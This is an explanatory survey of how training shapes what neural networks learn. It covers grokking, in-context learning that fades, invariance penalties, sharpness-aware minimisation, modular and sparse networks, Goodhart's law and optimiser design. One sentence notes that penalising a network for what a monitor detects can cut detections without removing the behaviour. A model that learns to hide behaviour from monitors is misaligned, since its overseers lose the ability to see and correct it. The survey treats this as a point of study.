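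A network can fit the training pairs by storing each one with its answer, or by using a general method that treats numbers as angles. On a clock with 113 hours, turning the hand from 0 by $a$ hours and then by $b$ hours leaves it at $a+b$ modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues found this method in a trained network by decoding its weights. The network used several clocks at once, each with a different frequency. The parts of a network that carry out a method are called a *circuit*.

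In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why the general circuit replaces the memorising one. They trained networks on cross-entropy with *weight decay*, another name for the L2 penalty. A network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower the cross-entropy by giving the right answers higher scores, but that takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces high scores with small weights, and training on the total loss favours the more efficient circuit.

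The memorising circuit comes first because the network learns it faster. In one run, the network classified all its training examples correctly by step 200, when its weights were at their largest. Over the next 1,300 steps, the weights shrank while the general circuit overtook the memorising one. The test loss began to fall only at about step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. The general circuit had therefore been growing long before the test results improved.

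Which circuit is more efficient depends on the number of training examples. Suppose that storing one example adds 1 to the penalty, while the general circuit adds 500 however many examples there are. Memorising then adds less to the penalty with 100 examples, and the general circuit adds less with 2,000. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size. To check the reasoning, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that relied on the general circuit did not.

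The theory also predicts that a network can lose the rule. Varma and colleagues took networks that had reached 100% test accuracy and continued training them on a small subset of the examples. If the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, although the networks still answered the training examples correctly. They call this *ungrokking*. As the theory predicted, the subset size at which it happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

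Ungrokking is stronger evidence that ordinary training can remove a perfect rule than the gradient-descent runs on Dyck-1 are. The rule answered every remaining training example correctly, so fitting them did not require dropping it. Weight decay favoured the rule on the large dataset and memorisation on the small one.

However, the critical size for a given task varies with the network's starting weights. Networks that started with the rule ended at about 70% test accuracy when trained on 800 to 1,000 examples. One that started from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues accept that the concept is oversimplified, because the starting weights affect which circuits training finds.

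### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, since grokking sometimes happens without it. They suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent may have a similar effect. This is plausible because gradient descent tends toward large margins, which are close to what they mean by efficiency.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains why grokking is rare without weight decay. Suppose a network chooses between two answers and scores the right one 2 points higher, which gives it a probability of 0.88. Doubling both scores raises that probability to 0.98 without changing which answer the network chooses. Once a network fits its training data, gradient updates mostly scale the scores up in this way, so the scores keep growing.

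Eventually the computer runs out of precision. To turn scores into probabilities, it adds up their exponentials. If a wrong answer's score is 17 points below the right answer's, its share of this sum is about 0.00000004, which is too small to register when added to 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. When this happens to every wrong answer, the right answer's computed probability is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly zero. The gradient for the right answer's score also becomes zero, which can stop learning before the network has found the rule.

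Several interventions support this explanation. Computing the probabilities with 64-bit numbers let networks generalise further before they stopped learning. Prieto and colleagues also replaced the exponential with a function that grows linearly for positive scores. Networks then grokked modular addition from 40% of the pairs without weight decay, whereas with ordinary cross-entropy they had performed at chance. Their weights grew substantially as they grokked, so grokking does not require the weights to shrink.

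A further change, discarding the part of the gradient that points along the current weights at each step, removed the delay. That part mainly rescales the scores. The network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps and never went through a phase of memorising without generalising. On this account, weight decay helps because it counteracts the scaling.

The delay also depends on how the inputs are represented. Grokking experiments normally give each number its own input unit, which makes the pairs easy to memorise. When Prieto and colleagues instead represented each number by 14 random binary digits, training and test accuracy on the same arithmetic rose together without any regularisation, so modular addition alone does not cause the delay.

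Too much weight decay can prevent generalisation. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove this for a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each input has a weak *core* feature, equal to the label $y$ (1 or −1) times a small number $\varepsilon$, and $d$ random features that have nothing to do with the label. The model is

$$f(x) = u\,v\,x_{\text{core}} + w\cdot z,$$

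where $z$ contains the random features. Their weights $w$ quickly fit chance patterns in the training labels. The core feature's weight is a product of two factors and its signal is weak, so it grows slowly. The model can therefore memorise first and generalise later without any weight decay, as long as it has more examples than random features.

With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the core feature's contribution to the output ends at

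$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon q}\right)$$

times the label, where $q$ is the share of the labels that the random features cannot fit. With 400 examples and 360 random features, $q$ is about 0.1. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.0001$ leaves the contribution at 0.9, but $\lambda = 0.001$ reduces it to zero. In simulations with these numbers, the model never reached 95% test accuracy at the stronger setting.

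A transformer with fewer than 12,000 weights gave a similar result. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026), a single-author preprint, counts a run as having grokked if it ever reaches 70% accuracy on held-out inputs. As weight decay increased from zero, the share of runs that grokked rose from 20% to 90% and then fell to zero. The networks that generalised did so soon after memorising the training examples, so the result is more about whether networks learned the rule than how long they took.

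### Do general circuits usually win?

Before most of this work, Pope (2022) proposed in *Hypothesis* that gradient descent is biased towards general circuits. As in the shared-gradient account, he reasons that a circuit that gives correct predictions on many training examples receives more reinforcement than one that works on a single example. He expects shallow circuits to form first and then merge into more general ones, until a single circuit computes the whole rule. For example, a network learning multiplication modulo $p$ might for a time use plain multiplication, which is correct whenever the product is less than $p$.

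By "general", Pope means only that a circuit serves many training examples. He gives the example of a circuit that stores two examples together, which is more general than two separate circuits but would be no better on new inputs. His argument therefore needs another step to explain why a circuit would work on new inputs. He suggests that once a circuit handles enough examples, it can handle more only by computing the rule behind them. He didn't test this hypothesis in the essay.

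Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the efficiency paper with Varma, had proposed that the change from memorising to the general rule is sudden. In his account, the memorising network gives its answers slightly less than full probability, and training changes its weights almost at random until they implement the rule. He thought the switch takes many steps only because the gradients are small by then, which implies that a higher learning rate should speed it up.

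Tom Lieberum tried this in the comments under Pope's essay. On modular addition, a tenfold increase cut the time from about 1,700 steps to 150. In Pope's own runs, a fiftyfold increase helped, but the network never converged with a tenfold increase. On a harder task involving permutations, no increase worked. Shah conceded that the results counted against his account, but Pope did not think faster convergence would have favoured either side. These quick, informal experiments did not settle whether the change is gradual.

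Shah also questions how far grokking represents training in general. Language models seldom seem to grok, so he wanted an explanation that would not apply to them. He suggested that grokking happens when a task has only two solutions, memorising and the true rule, with no useful steps in between. He thinks most networks probably combine shallow circuits into slightly more general ones, which would explain why their losses fall smoothly.

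Varma and colleagues agree about this limit. Their explanation of grokking assumes two distinct groups of circuits with nothing between them, but a language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these probably vary widely in efficiency and in how fast the network learns them. Experiments on modular addition can therefore show that a network may replace memorisation with a rule, but not how often this happens when many partial rules are available and each is good enough for some of the data.

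*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a write-up from a 2023 research programme, predicts that training will often stop at such partial rules. Gradient descent makes changes that lower the loss now, so it tends to add to its current solution instead of replacing it with a simpler one. For example, guessing 20 two-way choices correctly all at once takes about a million random attempts, but guessing two circuits of 10 choices each takes only about 2,000 in total, because each circuit lowers the loss on its own and can be found separately.

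In the essay's main experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, and either one was enough to determine the label. The network learned to use both, at similar rates. Using both lowers the loss. For example, if the digit method and the pattern method each give the answer for 90% of images and fail independently, a network with one method has to guess on 10% of images. A network with both guesses on only 1%, so its loss is ten times lower.

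This is good evidence that training does not simply find the shortest sufficient solution, but much weaker evidence that it favours shallow rules over general ones, because the digit and the pattern were designed to be about equally complex. The essay's second example is modular addition, where the redundant circuits are clocks of different frequencies that all follow the general method. These circuits often formed two or three at a time, which would be unlikely in a purely greedy search.

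### General solutions that fade

Pope's hypothesis implies that general circuits should eventually predominate. But in a series of experiments on *in-context learning*, in which a network infers a task from examples in its input, a general solution appeared first and then faded.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each input was a list of eight labelled characters, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. But every class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights and ignore the list.

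To find out which method a network was using, they gave it lists in which the two classes had been randomly relabelled as 0 and 1, so that only copying from the list would work. Accuracy rose well above chance (50%), then declined as training went on, while the training loss continued to fall. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, whereas most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million steps.

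Singh and colleagues call this, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one. It is also a difficult case for Pope, because the copying circuit is the more general of the two by his definition, and it still declined. Copying from the list works on every training example, while a stored label helps with only one class. The copying circuit did not last longer in deeper networks. Training on more classes slowed its decline, perhaps because the network then sees each class less often.

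Adding an L2 penalty seemed to prevent the decline, at least up to a certain strength. Varma and colleagues suggest that efficiency explains this too, since storing thousands of labels requires larger weights than a general copying method does. Another remedy is to change the labels from one list to the next, as meta-learning does.

In some tasks the specialised solution has a lower loss than the general one. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from example points. When the training data contained an intermediate variety of relationships, the networks at first behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear relationship, and later specialised in the relationships from training. Specialising improves predictions on the training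 distribution because a network can identify the right relationship from fewer points when it only has to choose among those in the training data.

Carroll and colleagues explain the order of events by a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, and support this with measurements of the networks' complexity. Minimum description length (MDL) illustrates such a trade-off simply. Suppose the general solution takes 1,000 fewer bits to write down but needs 0.01 more bits to encode each training example. It then has the shorter total description up to 100,000 examples, and the specialised solution does beyond that. A preference for simplicity can therefore favour the general rule early on but be outweighed as evidence about the training distribution accumulates.

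*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related conclusion from a simplified model that chooses between two predictors, one based on the input list and the other on stored information. The paper identifies conditions on the data under which in-context learning appears and later disappears. A full transformer trained on the same kind of data behaved similarly.

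### Equal test scores, different rules

Chance also affects which solution a network reaches. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test set.

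They then tested the models on sentence pairs where shared words are misleading, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, ranged from 0% to 66% across the models. Some models had apparently learned to rely on shared words much more than others, though neither the training procedure nor the ordinary test scores distinguished them. BERT is far larger than the networks in the grokking experiments, so this variation also occurs in larger models.

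Runs with the same seed may still have different outcomes. Ootani repeated runs with the same data, starting weights and order of examples, but changed the number of processor threads, which alters only the order in which the computer adds numbers and hence the rounding. This changed whether the network grokked in 49 of 300 cases. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed the outcome in 19 of 100. Neither change detectably affected the overall share of runs that succeeded. A single run is therefore weak evidence of whether a method produces general rules, at least when the amount of training data is near the threshold.

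Ootani's data also show that a shortage of examples can easily be mistaken for a lack of ability. He trained a network to compute $ab+cd$ modulo 10. It failed with all ten seeds when trained on about 8% of the possible inputs, but succeeded with all five seeds he tried when trained on 40%.

A network can also predict new cases accurately without computing the law that generated them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' later positions accurately. They then fine-tuned it on a small amount of data to output the gravitational force on each planet. The forces it output were wrong, although a network that relied on Newton's laws to predict orbits should have learned this task easily. The formula that best described these forces was not Newton's and varied from one sample of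 solar systems to another.

Predicting an orbit does not require knowing the force that causes it. A planet circling a single star follows an ellipse, and Kepler described such orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. A network that continues the ellipse can have almost the same loss as one that computes gravity, so training on that loss does little to favour learning the law. The probe is not conclusive, because a network might represent the force in a form that brief fine-tuning does not reveal.

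## Experiments with penalty terms added to the loss

When the ordinary loss $L$ does little to favour a property, a trainer can add a regulariser $R$ that favours it. The gradient of $L+\lambda R$ is $\nabla L+\lambda\nabla R$, so each step balances lowering $L$ against lowering $R$. Lowering $R$ by one unit offsets a rise of $\lambda$ units in $L$. Training settles where any small change that lowers $R$ would raise $L$ by $\lambda$ times as much.

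A penalty can fail because training does not lower $R$ enough, or because $R$ falls but the network still lacks the property the trainer wanted. The experiments below need checking for both problems.

### Trade-offs that no fixed weight reaches

Suppose training can reach only three models, and the trainer needs $R$ to be at most 5.

| Model | $L$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
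| C | 10 | 0 |

B is the right choice because it has the lowest loss among the models that meet the limit. But B has a lower total than A only if $\lambda$ is above 1.2, and a lower total than C only if $\lambda$ is below 0.8, so no value of $\lambda$ gives B the lowest total. If B's loss were 4 instead of 6, any $\lambda$ between 0.8 and 1.2 would work. On a plot of $L$ against $R$, B would then lie below the straight line from A to C. When the set of achievable trade-offs is not convex, some of the best ones lie above such a line, and minimising a weighted sum does not find them.

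Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the continuous example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the solution is $x=\pi/6$, where the loss is about 0.87. Replacing the limit with a penalty gives the sum $\cos x+\lambda\sin x$. For every $\lambda$ below 1, this sum is lowest at $x=\pi/2$, which breaks the limit. For every $\lambda$ above 1, it is lowest at $x=0$, which lowers $\sin x$ more than necessary and raises the loss to 1. With $\lambda\approx0.58$ the two gradients cancel at $\pi/6$, but that point is a maximum of the sum, so gradient descent moves away from it.

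They argue that trainers should write a non-negotiable requirement as a constraint, $R(w)\le\varepsilon$, and let $\lambda$ change during training. The simplest way is the Lagrangian method, which alternates ordinary steps on the weights with the update

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(R(w)-\varepsilon)\big).$$

The weight on the penalty grows while the network violates the limit and shrinks when the network satisfies it with some margin. On the cosine problem, this rule alone does not converge, but a damped version found the right answer at every limit tested.

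Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that target, and the closest gave 74% accuracy. The Lagrangian method hit the target with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid, and reached 84% accuracy when it did. The researchers concede that a finer search between two of the fixed weights might have found one that worked, but each attempt requires a full training run. In a test with sparse networks, it took seven runs to find a penalty weight that left half the connections in use.

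They also argue that constraints improve accountability, because lowering $\lambda$ relaxes a requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see that a limit has moved from 5 to 6. They accept that penalties suit preferences rather than requirements, and that a network can meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data. A constraint therefore helps reduce $R$ to a chosen level but doesn't guarantee the wanted property.

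### Invariance across environments

If the training data come from several sources, called *environments*, a shortcut may be more reliable in some than in others. A penalty based on that difference can separate the shortcut from the rule.

The standard test is Colored MNIST, in which a network classifies handwritten digits as below five or not. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time. Each digit also has a colour, which matches the label 90% of the time in one environment, 80% in another and only 10% in a third. A network trained on the first two environments is more accurate there if it uses colour, but it then fails in the third.

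*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for internal features on which the same final layer is the best one in every environment. The practical version multiplies the network's output by a number $v$ and penalises any environment whose loss would change if $v$ moved away from 1:

$$R(w)=\sum_e\left(\frac{d}{dv}\,L_e(v f_w)\Big|_{v=1}\right)^2,$$

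where $L_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$.

A linear model with one weight for shape and one for colour shows how this can work. With squared error and unlimited data, plain training on the first two environments gives shape a weight of about 0.29 and colour a weight of about 0.60. When shape and colour disagree, the model's prediction matches colour, so it is right 10% of the time in the third environment. The penalty is zero for only two models. One always outputs zero, and the other has weights of 0.5 for shape and 0 for colour. The second uses only shape and is right 75% of the time in every environment.

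A second shortcut, texture, could match the label 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second. In both environments, colour and texture would then both be right on 72% of examples and both wrong on 2%, and only one would be right on the rest. A model that uses only their sum has zero penalty and a squared error of 0.34, compared with 0.75 for the model that uses shape, so the penalised loss is lower for the two shortcuts than for the rule. Adding a third training environment in which colour and texture were both 80% reliable would make the shortcut model's penalty nonzero, but a trainer generally needs more environments as the number of shortcuts grows.

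Memorisation is a more serious problem for large networks. If a network fits every training example exactly, its squared error and the derivative in the penalty are both zero in every environment, so $R$ is zero whatever the network outputs on new inputs. The worst-group loss, used on its own, failed for much the same reason.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and seven other methods with plain training on the pooled data. Its benchmark, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. With a modern architecture and standard random alterations of the images, plain training performed as well as the best methods.

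*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports averages of 63.3% for plain training and 61.6% for IRM over five of the datasets. IRM was ahead by about a point on two of them and seven points behind on the largest. A few methods do slightly better than plain training. One is CORAL, which penalises differences between environments in the mean and covariance of the network's features. It averaged 71.8%, against 70.9% for plain training, over a different selection of datasets in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022).

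IRM barely helped even on Colored MNIST. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports accuracies of 21.5% for IRM and 21.1% for plain training when the colours were reversed. The paper's own method reached 59.9%, so higher accuracy was possible.

The comparisons measure accuracy, not how far $R$ fell, so they do not show that the penalty itself caused the poor results. A poor choice of $\lambda$ may also explain them. A trainer with no data from the new environment usually picks the settings that do best on held-out examples from the old ones, and on Colored MNIST this favours networks that use colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete if it does not specify how to choose its settings.

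Later work has mostly made it harder for penalties to outperform plain training. *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) added specialised methods to a well-tuned plain baseline and found that none improved it and some made it worse. *ERM++* (2023) improved plain training further and, using a vision transformer, reports a 15% gain over the original baseline, though the change of architecture probably accounts for much of that. It also finds that recent specialised methods do better when they start from the improved baseline.

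### Flat minima

A minimum is *flat* if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and *sharp* if they raise it a lot. Many researchers expect flat minima to generalise better. One reason is that the weights at a flat minimum can be specified with less precision, so they have a shorter description, which is preferable under MDL.

*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) trains on the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

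$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(w+\delta)=L(w)+\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(w+\delta)-L(w)\Big].$$

The bracketed term penalizes sharpness, with $\lambda=1$. Each step moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This takes two gradient computations instead of one.

Sharpness is hard to define because two settings of the weights can give the same function but differ greatly in curvature. Take the model $f(x)=uvx$ with the loss $\frac12(uv-1)^2$. The weights $(u,v)=(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ both give $f(x)=x$, but the largest curvature is 2 at $(1,1)$ and about 100 at $(10,0.1)$. Researchers have since developed measures that such rescalings do not affect.

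In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) used two of these measures to test whether regularisers produce flatter minima. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, ten times under each of several conditions. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and order of examples in every condition. The table gives averages on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In the last two columns, higher values mean sharper minima, even for "relative flatness".

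| Training | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Altered images | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Altered images and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The unregularised networks were the flattest and the least accurate. SAM raised accuracy by more than seven points and made the minima sharper on both measures. A third measure, the average change in loss after tiny random changes to the weights, rose about fourfold. But on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, SAM alone improved accuracy and made the minima slightly flatter, as did SAM on CIFAR-10 with the smallest radius tested.

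The bracketed term in SAM's objective is the largest rise in loss within the full radius. None of these measures captures that quantity, so SAM may still have lowered its own penalty. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that SAM makes networks robust in certain important directions without making the minimum flat overall.

The largest differences in the table may also partly reflect how closely the networks fitted their training images. Networks trained without a regulariser classified every training image correctly, whereas those trained with altered images and SAM classified about 98% correctly. The Fisher–Rao norm depends on gradients that shrink as a network becomes confident, so a network that has fitted its data completely will tend to look flat. This is less of a concern when comparing SAM alone with no regulariser, because both sets of networks fitted every training image, although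 their confidence may have differed.

A simpler experiment separates sharpness from memorisation. Small networks learned to distinguish two rings of points, one inside the other. As the rings moved closer together, the minima became sharper, although every network still classified all the test points correctly. Training on random labels also made the minima sharper. Sharpness can come from memorised noise or from a correct boundary that passes close to the data, so a penalty on sharpness does not specifically target memorisation.

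### Modular networks

A penalty meant to produce modularity has to raise the loss when a network mixes unrelated computations. Qian, Liang and Fiete studied this in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), using a task with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on only one input. A modular network would process the inputs in four separate streams. Without a suitable penalty, fully connected networks mixed the inputs and separated them again later, which fits the data equally well.

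Their regulariser takes every connection, multiplies its squared weight by the squared activity of the unit that feeds it, and adds up the results:

$$R=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}^2\,h_j^2.$$

The penalty term is a sum derived by imagining that each unit's output contains random noise that grows with the unit's activity. It approximates how much error the noise causes.

The reason the penalty is higher when hidden units mix inputs is easiest to see in a variant with $|h_j|$ in place of $h_j^2$. Suppose a network has to copy two inputs, only one of which is active at a time, with value 1. If each input has its own hidden unit, one unit has value 1 and the penalty on the outgoing connections is 1. If the hidden units instead carry the sum and the difference of the inputs, each divided by $\sqrt2$, both have magnitude of about 0.71 and the penalty is about 1.41. Both networks have the same sum of squared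 weights, and therefore the same L2 penalty.

Networks trained with the regulariser developed four separate groups of connections, or modules, while networks trained with L2 did not. The modules were much weaker in networks built from units whose output levels off at high input. When the task required mixing two of the inputs before applying the functions, the network mixed them in its first layer and kept the streams separate afterwards.

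The difficulty is the amount of data. To find out that an output does not depend on a particular input, a network needs training points close enough together to compare. If the task has $D$ independent inputs and about $m$ points are enough to cover one of them, the estimate is roughly

$$N\sim D\,m^D,$$

up to a constant factor. With $m=10$, that is about 200 examples for two inputs and 40,000 for four. The number of examples at which modules appeared in the experiments also grew exponentially with $D$. A learner that already knew which output went with which input would need only about $m$.

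When Qian and colleagues added noise to the units, the networks that had formed modules coped better than L2-trained ones. The paper's striking results on out-of-distribution inputs, however, came from networks with separate streams built in by hand and only ordinary weight decay. These networks were trained on a bell-shaped function of two inputs, in the two quadrants where the inputs had the same sign. They usually got the other two quadrants right, while fully connected networks did not. In two or three runs out of 20, the hand-built networks learned a different function that matched the training quadrants but was wrong elsewhere. The experiments therefore do not show that the penalty itself produces this kind of generalization.

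### Sparse weights and readable circuits

Gao and colleagues made a network's weights sparse so that its circuits would be readable. They zeroed the smaller weights, which imposes sparsity as a constraint. They therefore had no penalty coefficient $\lambda$ to tune, and the network was certain to reach the intended sparsity.

It is harder to judge whether the networks became readable as a result. Their circuits were much smaller than those in ordinary models. Deleting the few parts of a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, which suggests that the full network relied on them.

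The best evidence comes from a circuit that determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and the model uses two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. From this description, Gao and colleagues predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and that a very long nested list would dilute the average until the model closed it with only one. The model made both mistakes. They had therefore understood the circuit well enough to predict its behaviour on unusual inputs, but the mistakes also showed that a readable circuit need not follow the general rule.

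These successes cover only a few tasks. The researchers picked three circuits to check by hand because they looked simple, and understood one of them only partly. In more complicated circuits, single parts still served several purposes.

For a model of fixed total size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but raises the loss. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and a lower loss. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, but hope to use them to study ordinary models.

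| Added term or constraint | Did training lower $R$? | Did the wanted property follow? |
|---|---|---|
| IRM penalty | The benchmarks did not measure it, and memorisation can bring it to zero | Little or no gain in new environments |
| SAM | Unclear, since other measures of sharpness usually rose | Better test accuracy, usually without flatter minima |
| Squared weights times squared activity | Probably, judging by the connections | Modules, but only with exponentially many examples |
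| Cap on nonzero weights | Yes, by construction | Smaller circuits, some of them readable, at 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

### When the penalty is only a proxy

The penalty $R$ is usually a proxy for a property people want the network to have, such as ignoring shortcuts or being understandable. Training lowers $R$ by whatever change of weights is easiest, and that change may not produce the property. For example, memorisation can bring the IRM penalty to zero while the network still relies on shortcuts. Penalising a network for what a monitor detects carries the same risk, because training can reduce the detections without removing the behaviour.

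*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) is named after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper draws on recent theorems about when pursuing a proxy stops helping. In these theorems, pursuing the proxy continues to help if the gap between the proxy and the goal takes extreme values less often than the goal itself does, but can become useless or even harmful if the gap does so more often.

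Suppose every candidate model has a true quality between 0 and 10, and a proxy measures it exactly for 999 models in 1,000 but overrates the remaining one by a random amount of up to 1,000. Choosing the model with the highest proxy score out of ten gives an average true quality of about 9. The highest scorer out of 10,000 will almost certainly be an overrated model, with an average true quality of only about 5, the same as a model chosen at random. If overrated models also tend to be bad, choosing from 10,000 will give a worse result on average than choosing at random.

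The theorems cover only certain families of distributions, but Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for human preferences can go wrong in so many ways. They say that nobody can predict where further optimisation starts to do harm, and they call for a limit on optimisation. We don't know how often extreme gaps occur, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that they are common.

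People can find the turning point by experiment when they can measure the goal directly. In tests of SAM on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 83.5% as the radius grew to 0.25, then fell to 62.9% at 0.5. Finding that limit meant training with a radius beyond it, which does no harm with an image classifier. The argument for stopping early is strongest for systems where going too far could not be undone.

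## Experiments that change the optimiser, the architecture or the updates

A trainer can also keep the per-example loss and change the optimiser, the architecture or the updates, which leaves no penalty weight to tune. Some of these changes guarantee a property in every network they produce, while others make it more likely. For a few, researchers have only observed the property in a handful of networks.

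### Optimisers designed for a property

Researchers usually judge an optimiser by how fast it lowers the loss. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should also design optimisers to produce the properties they want. The architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimiser affects which of those training can reach. The margin theorems show this effect for simple models.

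Many optimisers multiply the gradient $g$ by a matrix $P$, called a preconditioner, so that each step is $-\eta P g$. Adam's matrix is diagonal, so it rescales the gradient on each weight separately. Shampoo's matrix also has off-diagonal entries, which let the gradient on one weight affect the step on another.

This matters when two weights affect the output in the same way. Suppose the output is $w_1+w_2$ and it is 1 too low. Raising either weight by 1 would correct it, so a method that works out each weight's step separately may raise both by 1 and overshoot. A method that allows for the interaction can raise each by a half. Pascanu and colleagues think that repeated overshooting spreads a network's internal activity over more dimensions than the task needs, which leaves less room for later tasks.

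They tested this on *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task ruins performance on an old one. The loss on the new task includes no examples of the old one, so it does not reward keeping the old skill. The researchers trained small networks with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels rearranged differently. They compared Shampoo with SGD and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. They tuned each optimiser separately and ran ten seeds, starting all three from the same weights in each trial.

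At the end, the Shampoo networks had the highest average accuracy over the three tasks. Their representations also had a lower effective rank, meaning that the hidden units' activity varied substantially in fewer directions. In another test, networks learned the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. The network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair. The Shampoo network also lost accuracy on earlier pairs, but not all of it. Adam still did worse with a lower learning rate.

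In these experiments, small networks forgot less on handwritten digits, but no theorem guarantees this. The experiments also don't establish that the change in rank reduced forgetting, because changing the optimiser changed both. Pascanu and colleagues call their examples "more akin to thought experiments" than a contribution to method.

Their example about sparsity has a clearer mechanism. An existing method, Power-propagation, writes each weight as $\theta=\phi^\alpha$ with $\alpha>1$ and trains $\phi$ instead. Ignoring signs, the chain rule gives

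$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi}=\alpha\,\phi^{\alpha-1}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta},$$

so the gradient nearly vanishes when $\phi$ is close to zero. A small change in $\phi$ changes $\theta$ by $\alpha\phi^{\alpha-1}$ times as much, which brings in the same factor again. For small steps, then,

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\eta\,\alpha^2\,|\theta|^{\beta}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta},\qquad \beta=2-\frac{2}{\alpha}.$$

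The trainer can therefore drop $\phi$ and multiply the gradient on each weight by $|\theta|^\beta$. The same gradient then moves large weights further than small ones, which hardly move.

The two-weight regression with input $(1,2)$ and target 5 shows the effect. If both weights start at 0.01 and the steps are very small, training ends at these points:

| $\beta$ | Final weights |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary gradient descent) | (1.00, 2.00) |
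| 1 | (0.16, 2.42) |
| 2 | (0.02, 2.49) |

The second weight has the larger gradient, so it grows faster than the first, as it did when each weight was the product of two factors that started at 0.1. The result for $\beta=1$ is the same as in that model because the two methods follow the same path when the steps are small.

Scaling by size makes sparse solutions more likely but does not guarantee them, since weights needed to fit the data will still grow. It can also keep the wrong weight. If the true rule depends only on the first input, all three solutions in the table are wrong, and the sparsest is the furthest from it. Training is also slower, because a small weight takes many steps to move away from zero. Pascanu and colleagues say that $\beta$ and the learning rate need careful tuning.

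They argue that no standard penalty added to the loss would have exactly this effect. However, a less familiar penalty does reproduce the end point in the regression. For $\beta=1$, training reaches the solution that minimises $\sum_i\theta_i(\ln(\theta_i/0.01)-1)$ among those that fit the example.

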